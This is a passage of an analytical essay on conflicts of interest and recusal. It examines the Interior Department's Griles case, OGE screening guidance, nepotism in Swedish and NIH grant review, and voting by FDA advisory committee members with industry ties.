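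Fisher told investigators she had suggested to Griles that perhaps he should not be involved, since he used to represent clients who now wanted to work in the area. He replied that it was all right because this was a policy issue, not a specific matter involving only his former clients.

His defence had some basis. The Bush administration had made more gas production a priority, and a deputy secretary with no history in the industry might have made the same decision. But the plan covered one area of Wyoming, where a limited number of companies wanted to drill, and some of them had helped pay for the environmental study. The word "only" weakens his defence, because a matter can involve specific parties without involving a former client alone. A contract with six bidders, for example, is a specific matter for all six.

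Griles seems to have abandoned the argument. Fisher said that after a newspaper questioned his role, he told her she had been right and that his ethics lawyers all agreed he should have stayed out. Yet the department's ethics office had decided in 2002 that his contact with the EPA was proper. The department's Inspector General later found that two lawyers who had discussed the matter with Griles did not know the full list of his or Himmelstein's former clients.

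The Inspector General also examined a dinner at the home of Himmelstein, whose clients had many issues before the Interior Department. Griles had invited several senior Interior officials. Rebecca Watson, the assistant secretary for land and minerals, told investigators that she had felt uncomfortable about going and thought it improper for Griles to hold the event there. Recusal from particular matters could not have prevented the dinner, because Himmelstein could benefit from meeting the officials who issued permits even if nobody discussed any permits.

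Griles had also recused himself from matters concerning a company called Advanced Power Technologies, but the Inspector General described efforts by his aides to help it win Interior contracts. Whether or not Griles knew about those efforts, the aides had influence because they worked for him.

One of the weaker accusations concerned the merger of the oil companies Chevron and Texaco. Griles had taken part in government business on the merger, although his old firm had represented Chevron. The firm said he had not represented Chevron himself, and Griles said its lobbying disclosures had listed him as Chevron's representative by mistake. Himmelstein could not explain why Chevron's first six cheques to the firm were marked "Attention: Steve Griles". Investigators did not find that Griles had broken the law in this matter.

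### What the investigators concluded

Inspector General Earl Devaney released his report in March 2004. He collected the facts but left the legal judgement to OGE, which cleared Griles on nearly all the charges. OGE reached no conclusion on the dinner or the call to the EPA, saying that the department was primarily responsible for deciding whether Griles had broken the rules. On the call, it wrote that "we would have advised Mr. Griles not to contact" the EPA, because the plan had clearly involved former clients.

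Norton announced the same day that this closed the issue. She said Griles had already acknowledged that he should have used better judgement about the dinner, and had improved his ethics screening. Senator Joe Lieberman, who had asked for part of the investigation, disagreed. He described the report as a disturbing picture of repeated questionable conduct in a Senate Governmental Affairs Committee statement titled *Foxes Guarding the Foxes -Again*. Norton's summary was too generous, since OGE had left two questions open and told her department to answer them. But nobody had found that Griles had violated his recusal agreement.

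Devaney blamed Griles in part for a lax understanding of his recusals, but he criticised Griles's advisers at least as harshly. In the passages that City Ethics reprints, he compares the appointment to "a train wreck waiting to happen" and calls the department's ethics programme incapable of handling it. Its advisers gave narrow legal answers and left appointees to decide how their conduct would look to a reasonable outsider. He recommended that political appointees get ethics advice only from a full-time ethics official or that official's designated assistant. He also asked for better records and for advisers willing to say no to senior people.

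Investigators had to subpoena former clients to find out whom Griles and his partners had represented. An official can't reliably avoid his former clients' business without a complete list of them.

Griles pleaded guilty in 2007 to obstructing a Senate investigation into the lobbyist Jack Abramoff. The plea damages his general credibility, but it concerned a separate matter and doesn't show that he broke his promise to stay out of former clients' business.

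### OGE's model screen

OGE had published advice on preventing this sort of trouble three years before Griles called Fisher. In the model letter attached to Potts's 1999 memorandum, the employee names the interest, such as 500 shares in a particular company, and describes the matters that might affect it. Potts warns against general promises to avoid anything that might affect a financial interest, because they may not alert the employee when such a matter comes up.

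The employee then chooses gatekeepers, people who see papers or meeting requests before the employee does. Gatekeepers must know about the disqualifying interest but need not be ethics officials. If one assistant handles most of the employee's documents and another the calendar, both can serve. They keep matters covered by the recusal or pass them to whoever is acting in the employee's place. The employee also tells immediate subordinates, and sometimes the whole office, not to send such matters.

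The employee promises to revise the letter when circumstances change. Potts's examples are promotions, new duties, new assets and changes in a spouse's clients. He suggests making a record if a document or caller gets past the gatekeepers by accident. The employee remains responsible even with gatekeepers in place, and a footnote to the memorandum summarizes the employee's duty as "just don't do it".

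Much of the arrangement was optional, and still is. Under the current regulation, most employees don't have to put a recusal in writing unless an ethics agreement or a superior requires it, and the advice is weakest for the officials with the most power over their staff. The eCFR gives the example of an assistant secretary of the Interior who owns a holiday property beside land that the government may add to a national park. Because assistant secretaries assign their own work, this one can recuse by not taking part, though OGE says it "might be wise" to notify a superior and tell subordinates not to raise the subject.

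In March 2002, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) began requiring agencies to provide evidence that appointees had complied with certain recusals under the impartiality rules. The requirement covered nominees whose forms OGE processed after that date, and Griles had taken office the year before.

OGE issued a second memorandum on screening, *18 U.S.C. § 208 Recusal Obligations and Screening Arrangements*, on 1 June 2004, eleven weeks after the Griles report. The 1999 memorandum had covered only two grounds for recusal, section 208 and the impartiality rule. The new one added a third, an extraordinary payment from a former employer. Griles was still receiving instalments from his old firm, so the new memorandum may have been OGE's response to his case.

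The 2004 memorandum followed the Griles case and may have been partly a response to it, but it also continued work that OGE had begun before anyone knew about his call to the EPA. OGE had been tightening its checks on recusals since at least 2002, and Griles was not the only Interior official under investigation. In August 2003, OGE asked the Interior Department's Inspector General to look into William Myers, the department's chief lawyer, over alleged contacts with his former law firm and its clients (Interior Department Office of Inspector General, *Report of Investigation*, 2003).

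OGE updated the guidance again in 2014, according to a note it later added to Potts's memorandum. Revised ethics regulations took effect in August 2024 and, among other changes, moved the catch-all in the impartiality rule to a new paragraph. In July 2026, the eCFR still showed the May 2024 version of the section 208 rules, so the particular-matter test had not changed and most written recusals were still optional.

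### Incoming papers and outgoing calls

This kind of screen helps most when an official would otherwise break his recusal by accident. A deputy secretary receives far more paper than he can read closely, and he may not notice that a permit applicant is a subsidiary of a former client. A gatekeeper with a good list can catch the connection. The written notice also gives colleagues a reason to refuse him if he asks about the case, and investigators can later compare his conduct with it.

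A gatekeeper would have done less to stop Griles from intervening with the EPA, because a gatekeeper sorts what comes in and Griles made the call himself. Fisher, at another agency, came closest to acting as a gatekeeper, and Griles dismissed her warning. To prevent the call, his staff would have needed to know which companies were behind the Wyoming plan, and one of the staff would have had to tell the second most powerful person in the department not to make it. OGE's model doesn't give the gatekeeper the independence to do that, and it doesn't include the kinds of penalties or locked files that law firms use.

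The model letter also covers only the matters that the underlying recusal covers. Its section 208 part applies to any particular matter that would affect the employee's finances, so a careful gatekeeper should keep the truck-safety standards away from an official who owns haulage shares. The impartiality part applies only to matters with specific parties, and neither part applies to broad policy. Griles could have followed his agreement perfectly and still argued for faster gas drilling on public land, while subordinates who knew his views decided the individual cases.

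An agency can ask for more than the standard promise. Potts says that if an employee uses the impartiality procedure for a relationship the rule doesn't list and then commits to recuse, the commitment is binding. He adds in the same passage that employees must do their jobs whenever nothing disqualifies them. A deputy secretary of the Interior who stayed out of all energy policy would have given up a considerable part of his job.

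## Swedish medical research grants

Nobody could measure how much the officials around Griles favoured the companies he had once represented. Favouritism is easier to study in grant committees because their members score applicants. In the 1990s, two Swedish medical researchers obtained the scores from one national competition and found that applicants with a tie to a committee member did better, even though the rules barred that member from scoring them. Their advantage was about as large as the one men had over women.

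Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold, of Göteborg University, set out to study sex discrimination because women who applied to the Swedish Medical Research Council for postdoctoral fellowships had been succeeding less than half as often as men. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) is better known for its findings about women than for those about recusal. But the Swedish medical journal Läkartidningen (1996) reported both before the paper came out. It wrote that the study made the council's conflict-of-interest rules look ineffective, and quoted Wold as saying that a personal relationship with a reviewer was a clear "merit".

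### How the council scored applicants

The council at first refused to release its files. Swedish law gives everyone access to documents held by the state unless another law makes them secret, so Wennerås and Wold appealed. In 1995 the Administrative Court of Appeal ruled that the scores were official documents. As far as the two researchers knew, nobody had previously studied scores from real peer reviews for a large group of applicants.

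In the 1995 round, 62 men and 52 women applied for 20 fellowships. The council divided the 114 applicants by field among 11 committees of five reviewers each. Every reviewer gave an applicant between 0 and 4 points for scientific competence, for the relevance of the proposal and for the quality of its methods, then multiplied the three scores, for a maximum of 64. Each committee ranked its applicants by the average of the five reviewers' results and usually chose between one and three of those ranked highest. A board that included the 11 committee chairs made the final decision, awarding fellowships to 16 men and four women.

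If an applicant was associated with one of the reviewers, the evaluation form recorded the tie and that reviewer did not score the applicant. Ties were about equally common among women (six, or 12%) and men (eight, or 13%).

### The size of the bonus

Applicants with ties to a committee might have been better scientists, so Wennerås and Wold analyzed the competence scores with multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors adds to a score when the others stay the same. They measured each applicant's output in six ways, based on numbers of papers, citations and the prestige of the journals. The other factors were the applicant's sex, nationality, type of degree, field, university, committee, research experience abroad, any letter of recommendation and any tie to a reviewer.

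Three of the six measures of output produced statistically significant models, and "total impact" explained the scores best. It adds up the impact factors of the journals that published the applicant's papers. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations a paper in it receives in a year. A paper in *Nature* counted for 25 points and a paper in a very good specialist journal for about 3.

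| Measure of output | Extra competence points for men | Extra competence points for a tie | Extra output that would match a tie (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total impact | 0.21 | 0.22 | 67 impact points (29–105) |
| Impact of first-author papers | 0.24 | 0.20 | 21 impact points (6–36) |
| Citations of first-author papers | 0.23 | 0.23 | 42 citations in 1994 (23–61) |

The average applicant had a total impact of 40 points, so 67 extra points was more than one and a half times the average total. In the same model, each impact point added 0.0033 to the competence score, so an average publication record added about 0.13 points, compared with 0.22 for knowing a reviewer.

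A woman with a tie could expect roughly the same score as an equally productive man without one. A woman without a tie needed 131 extra impact points to match a man with one, and only three of the 114 applicants had that many in total.

The council multiplied each applicant's three scores together. The average man got 2.46 for competence on a four-point scale, so the extra 0.22 for a tie would raise his final score by about 9% if his other two scores stayed the same. Wennerås and Wold don't report whether a tie raised those scores too, or how many of the applicants with ties won fellowships.

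The study also had only 14 such applicants, so a few unusual people could have changed the estimate a good deal. The wide confidence intervals reflect this. Still, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this big. All three models gave similar answers, but this is only limited reassurance because they all include the same 14 people.

### Scoring the competition

Under the council's rule, a reviewer recused from an associate's application still scored the other applications in his committee, where an average of about ten applicants competed for one to three places. He could help his associate by giving the rivals lower scores. Wennerås and Wold do not discuss this gap in the rule.

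Low scores for rivals would look like a bonus for the tie, because the regression adjusts for differences between committees and so in effect compares applicants within the same committee. But a single reviewer's score made up only a fifth of each rival's average. To produce the whole 0.22, the recused reviewer would have had to score every rival 1.1 points lower than his colleagues did, and they would probably have noticed. A gap of half a point is more plausible and would account for 0.10, a little under half of the bonus. A recused reviewer who was just a strict marker would have had the same effect without intending it.

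The rest of the bonus, and possibly all of it, came from the four colleagues who did score the applicant.

### Why colleagues might have been generous

Wennerås and Wold write that the neutral members "compensated" by raising their scores. This is a guess about motives, because the files contained the members' scores but not their reasons.

Reviewers may have hoped for a favour in return. A reviewer who is generous to a colleague's former student this year may have a student of his own in the competition next year. If so, reviewers who expected to stay on the committee should have been more generous than those about to leave. Checking whether the colleague later returned the favour would require more than a single year of scores, and with 14 ties spread over 11 committees, few reviewers would have had a chance to repay anyone within the same round.

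A reviewer may favour a recused colleague's protégé out of loyalty, without expecting a favour in return. It is awkward to tell someone you work with that his protégé is mediocre, and giving the protégé a low score may feel disloyal even if the colleague never finds out. Loyalty and the hope of a favour would produce the same scores. Hiding each reviewer's marks from the recused colleague might help to separate the two motives, since a reviewer can't expect a favour to be returned if nobody knows about it.

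Recusal may even have prompted the generosity. When a reviewer sits out one application of ten, his colleagues learn that he is connected to the applicant, if they didn't know already. A reviewer can also use a declaration to recommend the applicant. *Peer reviewers' dilemmas* (Vallée-Tourangeau, Wheelock and colleagues, 2022) quotes a grant reviewer who thought of using the conflict-of-interest part of the form to declare knowing the lead applicant and to say that this knowledge suggested high quality. Another reviewer in the study worried that favouring known applicants would be unfair to unknown ones.

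The recused reviewer might also have influenced his colleagues before the meeting, by praising the applicant or by persuading them over the years that the kind of research his laboratory did mattered most. In the second case, they would have favoured anyone who did such research, including applicants he had never met. Wennerås and Wold controlled for scientific field but had no measure of the many rival approaches within a field.

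The remaining possibility is that the applicants with ties deserved their scores. Their total impact was higher on average, which justified part of their advantage, and the 0.22 was in addition to that part. But journal prestige is a crude measure of someone a few years out of a PhD. It doesn't show who had the ideas in a joint paper or who is good in a laboratory, and colleagues may learn this from the person who trained the applicant. Even the best model explained only 47% of the variation in competence scores.

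Wennerås and Wold answer that an applicant who does equally good research without belonging to a prestigious group should get the same reward. They are right about fairness, but their answer assumes that their measures capture research quality, which is the point in dispute. Their third model supports them better, because it counts other scientists' citations of the applicant's first-author papers, regardless of where the papers appeared, and still gives a bonus of 0.23. I think unmeasured quality is at most part of the explanation, though the data can't rule out a larger share.

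Following the applicants' careers would have been a better test. If those with ties later did worse than others with the same scores, the committees had scored them too generously. If they did just as well, the reviewers had probably noticed something that the publication counts didn't measure.

If the Swedish committees followed the recusal rule, the recused reviewers can't have inflated their associates' marks by scoring them. Differences in measured output are also an unlikely cause of the higher marks. The scores can't show whether the cause was favours, loyalty, earlier persuasion or quality that the output measures missed.

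### The follow-up

In 2008, Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten published *Persistent Nepotism in Peer-Review*, which repeated the analysis on later applications for Swedish medical research grants. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still received higher scores. Women, who had been penalized in the earlier analysis, now scored somewhat higher than comparable men.

This makes it less likely that the original bonus arose by chance from 14 unusual applicants. It also suggests that the bonus and the bias against women had different causes, since one could disappear without the other. But the second set of scores doesn't explain any better than the first why colleagues were generous.

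Evidence of this kind is scarce. Sandström (2011) writes that researchers seldom study conflicts of interest in grant review because they lack data, and cites these two Swedish studies as examples of the influence of a "friend" on the committee. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation*, also note that few observational studies exist. Most funders keep their scores secret, and a committee where recusal worked perfectly would have attracted little attention. The Swedish bonus may therefore not apply everywhere.

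### Bias and knowledge at the US National Institutes of Health

A funder worried about the Swedish results could extend recusal to anyone who works close to an applicant's field. The economist Danielle Li estimated what the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, might lose by doing this. Her figures here come from a draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013).

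The NIH already barred reviewers from discussing or voting on applications from their co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues. Li therefore looked at a weaker connection that the rules did not cover. She called an applicant "related" to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Such a reviewer may sincerely favour the applicant. Li quotes a reviewer who admitted thinking that people outside neurotoxicology, the reviewer's own speciality, were "not doing interesting science".

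Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, so simply comparing applicants they had cited with those they had not would have confused closeness with merit. Li avoided this by distinguishing between permanent and temporary members of NIH committees. Permanent members serve for four years and typically give the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members assess one or two. Permanent members therefore have more influence, although the two groups have similar scientific records. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

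Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. These grants required such strong preliminary results that many applicants had nearly finished part of the research when they applied, and they published it even if the NIH turned them down. She found those papers by matching their titles and abstracts with the titles of the applications. She then counted the citations to papers published so soon after the review that the grant could hardly have paid for them.

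Her sample contained 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005, of which roughly a quarter succeeded. One more permanent member among the related reviewers raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points. She attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias, as much as an applicant would gain from an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation.

The committees also judged these applicants more accurately. An application whose papers later earned 100 more citations was normally 0.67 percentage points more likely to be funded, but 1.09 points more likely if a permanent member was related to the applicant. Strong applicants therefore had more to gain from a close reviewer than weak ones, who could even receive lower scores because the reviewer saw the flaws in their proposals.

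Li then estimated what would happen if committees treated applicants related to permanent members as if they were unrelated, which would remove both the bias and the extra knowledge. About 2,500 decisions would change, and NIH-funded research would produce 2 to 3% fewer papers and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), says, a little more cautiously, that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the estimated loss at around 3%.

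That loss is modest, and a funder might reasonably accept it for a fairer competition. Citations are an imperfect measure of how well medical research serves its purpose. The estimate also assumes that nobody replaces the lost knowledge, but a funder could look for an expert with weaker ties to the applicants. A 3% average gain does not help a better applicant who lost to a reviewer's favourite. Li herself told the Association that a clubby field might put off students from minorities or rural universities.

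Her study estimates what a broader recusal rule might lose, but it doesn't test recusal, because the related reviewers stayed in the room and voted. The Swedish results suggest that such a rule might also reduce bias less than its supporters hope. If colleagues still favour an absent reviewer's preferred applicants, some of his bias remains even though the committee has lost his knowledge.

### Shared nationality in European grants

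Knowing an applicant's subject helps a reviewer judge the application, but other kinds of closeness may not. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub (2026), in *Homophily in grant evaluations*, studied 37,073 applications to the European Research Council. Each proposal had several reviews, so they could compare reviewers who worked in the applicant's country or shared the applicant's citizenship against reviewers who did neither.

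Reviewers who had something in common with the applicant gave higher scores, especially when they shared both country and citizenship. Sharing the applicant's sex had a smaller effect. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, unlike Li, doubt that better information explains the difference, and they also think shared scientific tastes are an unlikely explanation. The two studies are compatible because reviewers have usually read the papers they cite, whereas sharing an applicant's citizenship doesn't imply having read the applicant's work.

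Applicants were also more likely to get past the first stage if the panel's chair, or more of its members, shared their country of work or citizenship. This is only a correlation, and panels with more members from one country might, for example, cover subjects in which that country is strong. It also doesn't show whether chairs influenced anything beyond their own scores. No recused member was involved, so the pattern supports the Swedish finding only indirectly, by suggesting that reviewers' loyalties can extend well beyond their own students.

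### What a screen could have changed

An information screen around the Swedish committees would have barred the recused reviewer from discussing his associate with the four people scoring the application. Wennerås and Wold do not say whether he left the room, so even this might have been stricter than the committees' existing practice. To prevent him from praising the associate months earlier, the screen would have had to start as soon as he knew that the associate planned to apply. It would have been hard to enforce among scientists in one field, who meet at conferences and examine each other's students.

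A screen between the conflicted reviewer and his colleagues could not have made them forget that the applicant was his associate. They could have felt loyal to him or hoped for a favour without speaking to him, and the applicant's CV and publications would often have revealed the connection. He could also still have scored the applicant's rivals.

Sending the application to a different committee would have dealt with both problems better. The recused reviewer would no longer have scored his associate's direct competitors, and the new reviewers would have felt less obliged to him. But the council divided its committees by field, so the new reviewers would have known less about the subject, a drawback Li tried to measure. The chairs of all 11 committees also still sat together on the board that made the awards. Reviewers from abroad would have been more independent, though the European results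 suggest choosing them from several countries.

Wennerås and Wold wanted funders to open their files. They point out that Swedish reviewers did not resign in large numbers after the court made scores public in 1995, though defenders of secrecy might have predicted that they would. Openness lets outsiders discover a bonus like this one, and without access to the scores nobody would have known that the council's rule was failing. Openness doesn't seem to have been enough to remove the bonus, since Sandström and Hällsten found that ties still helped applicants years after the scores became public.

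## Drug advisory committees and clinical guideline panels

The committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs vote in public, and the agency publishes transcripts, so anyone can check how members with ties to drug companies voted. These committees only advise, but the FDA usually follows their advice. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked at 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that 88% of the agency's actions matched the committee's vote.

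### How the FDA screens its advisers

A drug committee typically has 11 standing members, and the FDA adds temporary members who know the subject of a particular meeting. Most members count as federal employees while they serve, so section 208 applies to them. Before each meeting, they declare any investments, consulting work, grants and other ties related to the topic. If FDA staff find a conflict, they either exclude the member or seek a waiver. If a tie only raises doubts about impartiality, the agency can issue an appearance authorisation, which is similar to a waiver.

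*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts recusals among the FDA's drug advisers. The two committees that review opioids held 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, for which the FDA sent 496 invitations. Members recused themselves 15 times, and the agency granted one waiver and seven appearance authorisations. The other drug committees had 123 recusals in 2,566 invitations, or about 5%, over a slightly shorter period. Nearly half of those recusals came from the cancer committee.

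The one waiver in the opioid group went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The meeting concerned an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. The FDA said it needed the member's expertise and noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

The public can read that waiver but not the authorisations, which the FDA says ethics regulations generally forbid it to release. The public also can't find out exactly how the agency decides who has a financial conflict. The FDA withdrew its published ten-step procedure in 2019 to update it and had not issued a replacement by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required guidance on the subject. The health department accepted GAO's recommendation to set a timetable. FDA staff rely on what members declare and don't check other sources, which they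 consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

The rules are looser for people who address the committee without belonging to it. The FDA can let a guest speaker with a conflict present without a formal waiver, provided the speaker acknowledges the interest at the meeting. Members of the public don't have to disclose anything. At one meeting in the early 2000s, a committee member recused himself because he had invented a competing product, then disclosed his conflict and presented to the same committee during the public hearing.

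### How members with ties voted

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) analysed the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie to an affected company. Committee members recused themselves only 22 times, about 1% of their appearances, and the transcripts gave a reason in only four cases. GAO's later recusal figures are higher, but they include anyone the FDA invited who then stayed away because of a possible financial conflict. Lurie and colleagues counted only the recusals that appeared in transcripts, so the difference may overstate how much stricter the FDA became.

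The researchers studied voting at the 76 meetings that held a yes-or-no vote on a specific product. They chose one question from each meeting and compared the votes of members who had ties with those of members who had none. They also recounted the votes without the members who had ties.

| Member's tie | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to members without that tie (95% confidence interval) | Meetings where the recount was less favourable to the drug | More favourable | No change |
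|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 27 | 5 | 3 |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 31 | 8 | 4 |

The recount columns make the effect of conflicts of interest look larger than it is, because removing members with ties shrinks the margin even when they voted like everyone else. If a committee votes 12 to 0 for a drug and three members have ties, removing them cuts the margin from 12 to 9. Up to half of the votes in each group were unanimously in favour.

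The relative likelihoods avoid this problem because they leave out unanimous votes. They show that members with ties to a competitor were more likely to vote for the drug, even though its approval might reduce the competitor's sales. The FDA concluded that members tended to vote against their own financial interests, and that the study was therefore evidence against the charge of tainted votes. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that a tie to any drug company may indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry.

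The FDA's point was reasonable, since a shareholder who helps a rival is not obviously acting out of greed. But people can be biased towards an industry without expecting to profit from each decision. The most important figure, for ties to the drug's own maker, is based on only 11 meetings and is compatible with anything from a large negative effect to a sizeable positive one.

The FDA commissioned a larger version of the study. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) covered 172 meetings, including some on medical devices and biological products. It found no evidence that a financial interest made members more likely to vote for that interest.

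Pham-Kanter (2014) did find such evidence in a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. She separated members with ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. The odds of voting for the maker were 1.49 times as high for members with ties to that company alone, and 4.97 times as high for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors did not differ significantly from members with no ties.

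*Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (The Incidental Economist, 2014) gives the same results as probabilities rather than odds. Committee members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the company, compared with 63% for those with ties only to that company and 84% for those who sat only on its advisory board.

That last gap is very large, but the payments may not have caused it. Companies presumably invite experts who already think well of their products, and those experts might have voted yes without joining the board. The cause hardly matters for a recusal rule, because either way the FDA could predict the vote fairly well before the meeting, but it does matter when deciding whether banning the payments would change anything.

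Other researchers have found much weaker effects. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, report a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they use the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, explained votes better than conflicts did. Taken together, the evidence most likely means that most ties matter little and a few matter a lot, so a rule that treats all ties alike will exclude many members whose ties matter little.

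### What a recount leaves out

When Lurie and colleagues removed the votes of members with ties, no committee's verdict switched between favourable and unfavourable. Supporters of the FDA took this as proof that its conflict-of-interest policies were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. The result covers only the 76 meetings with a usable vote, of which only 43 included anyone with ties, but the newspaper applied it to all 221 meetings.

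A bigger problem with using the recount this way is that it ignores how conflicted members may have influenced other members' votes. Suppose 12 members vote 8 to 4 for a drug, and three of the eight have ties to its maker. Without those three votes, the result is still 5 to 4 in favour. But suppose that during the discussion the three had persuaded one of the other five to vote yes. If the three had been absent, the drug would have lost by 5 to 4. The recount misses this because it still includes the persuaded member's yes.

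The error could also go in the opposite direction. Colleagues who know about the ties may discount what the three say or react against it, in which case the drug might have done better without the three.

Lurie and colleagues recognised this difficulty and tested whether committees with a higher share of members with ties were more favourable to the drug overall, as they should be if those members sway their colleagues. They found no significant relationship, and neither did Ackerley and colleagues in the larger sample. This is better evidence against influence than the recount, but it is a crude test because drugs differ so much. A committee may have many members with ties because few people understand the disease, and the drugs for that disease may be unusually good or bad.

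There is separate evidence that discussion changes votes on these committees. Until 2007, members voted aloud in turn and explained their votes. Since then, they have all voted at once. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 drug and device meetings from before and after the change. The share of questions with a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26%.

Most of the drop in unanimity went along with a change in the discussions, so it probably wasn't mainly due to members no longer copying those who voted before them. Once members could no longer wait to hear how the others voted, they discussed a wider range of topics. They also put more of their questions to each other. After the researchers accounted for the range of topics, the voting procedure itself had no statistically significant effect on unanimity. Drugs that committees recommended under the new procedure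 were also less likely to run into serious safety problems later.

This evidence doesn't directly concern conflicts of interest, but it makes it hard to believe that a member contributes only a vote. It also weakens the recount, which treats members' votes as independent. All the meetings in the 2006 study took place under the old procedure, and 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous. A conflicted member who spoke early could have influenced everyone who voted afterwards.

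Excluding the votes of members with conflicts sometimes changes a committee's recommendation. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the members with conflicts had been excluded, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

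That meeting fell outside the period of the 2006 study, and would not have qualified anyway because the FDA classed it as a meeting on general issues rather than a specific product. The FDA's 2002 disclosure guidance also left out general meetings. Between 2001 and 2004, members and voting consultants declared a conflict in 34% of their appearances at general meetings and 23% at product meetings. The transcripts gave no details for 60% of the conflicts at general meetings, where advice could affect the most products, compared with 14% at product meetings.

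Some reformers want to abolish the votes and keep only the discussion. Peter Lurie, by then at the consumer group CSPI (2024), told an FDA listening session that the committees should keep voting, although he described the relationship he had found as "small". Without votes, a member with a tie could still sway the discussion, and outsiders would lose their best way to notice.

### Letting experts speak but not vote

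If a member's influence comes partly from discussion, taking away the vote removes only some of it. A draft of the FDA's conflict-of-interest policy would have stopped members with financial conflicts from voting, but the agency dropped that provision from the final version, according to the Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Policy Allows Members With Financial Conflicts To Vote*.

HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* describes a survey of more than 400 current and former committee members. In it, 67% wanted experts with conflicts to take part without a vote, 23% would have let them vote, and 10% would have kept them out.

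Partial exclusion is more common on the panels that write clinical guidelines. Their guidance is general, so a guideline on high blood pressure can affect the sales of every drug for it. Depending on an expert's interests, the World Health Organization (WHO) can publish them and let the expert take part fully, exclude the expert from part of the meeting or from the decision concerned, or exclude the expert altogether. Similarly, a member of a NICE panel may carry on after declaring an interest, join the discussion without helping to form the recommendation, or leave the room.

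Medical societies have set different limits. The panel for the *Saudi Critical Care Society clinical practice guidelines* on preventing blood clots in injured patients allowed no direct financial conflicts. Members who had led research directly relevant to a recommendation could stay on the panel but could not vote on that recommendation. Up to 49% of the panel that wrote the *Society of Surgical Oncology Consensus Statement* on genetic tests for melanoma could have financial ties to affected companies, but its chairs had to be free of such ties from six months before their appointment until a year after publication.

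The Society's rule is unusual because it covers the months before and after the panel's work, when a company might offer the chair a reward. The 49% limit is less impressive because members with ties, though they can't outvote the others, need to persuade only a few colleagues to win a vote.

*Developing clinical practice guidelines* lists where a conflict can affect a guideline: the choice of question, the treatments compared, the interpretation of the evidence and, above all, the drafting of recommendations. A voting ban applies only after all of these steps. For instance, the Saudi panel's members could suggest questions, and the voting rule did not stop a researcher from proposing one that his own trial had answered.

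A better arrangement is to have people without conflicts do the drafting. For a WHO guideline on avian influenza, methodologists without conflicts prepared the evidence summaries and chaired the committee. Methodologists specialise in judging how reliable studies are, and usually have no stake in a particular treatment.

The American College of Chest Physicians tried something similar on a larger scale in the 2012 edition of its guidelines on antithrombotic drugs, which prevent or treat blood clots. It put a methodologist without important conflicts in charge of each chapter. Specialists with such conflicts could help gather and interpret the evidence, but the College planned to exclude them from the final decisions on recommendations. It treated intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones, so a researcher whose reputation depended on a particular trial could face the same restriction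 as a paid consultant.

This division of labour deals with the drafting, but the methodologist may still depend on the specialist. A specialist who helped run a trial may know why the investigators changed the dose halfway through or left out certain patients. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the methodologist has formal authority over the recommendation, but the specialist may keep much of the real authority. The methodologist is still better placed than the boss in their model, because someone trained to spot weak trials can often do so without knowing much about blood clots.

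### Whether other experts exist

Panels accept these compromises because they fear losing expertise, which sometimes happens. When an FDA committee met to consider whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart, no cardiologist took part because the committee's only one had a conflict of interest. Excluding him would have been easier to defend if the FDA had found another cardiologist.

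McComas (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, drew on responses from 92 members of 11 FDA committees. Many seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts. The respondents were not neutral judges, though, because the rules under discussion applied to them.

The FDA also paid for a study of whether it could find replacements for conflicted advisers, *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), which examined 16 committees. According to FDAnews' *Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest May Be Unavoidable*, the study found that more experienced members were more likely to have needed waivers, and that possible replacements might be unsuitable, unavailable or in need of waivers themselves. But the size of a member's financial interest was unrelated to expertise. This suggests that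 the FDA could turn away the people with the largest interests without losing its best experts.

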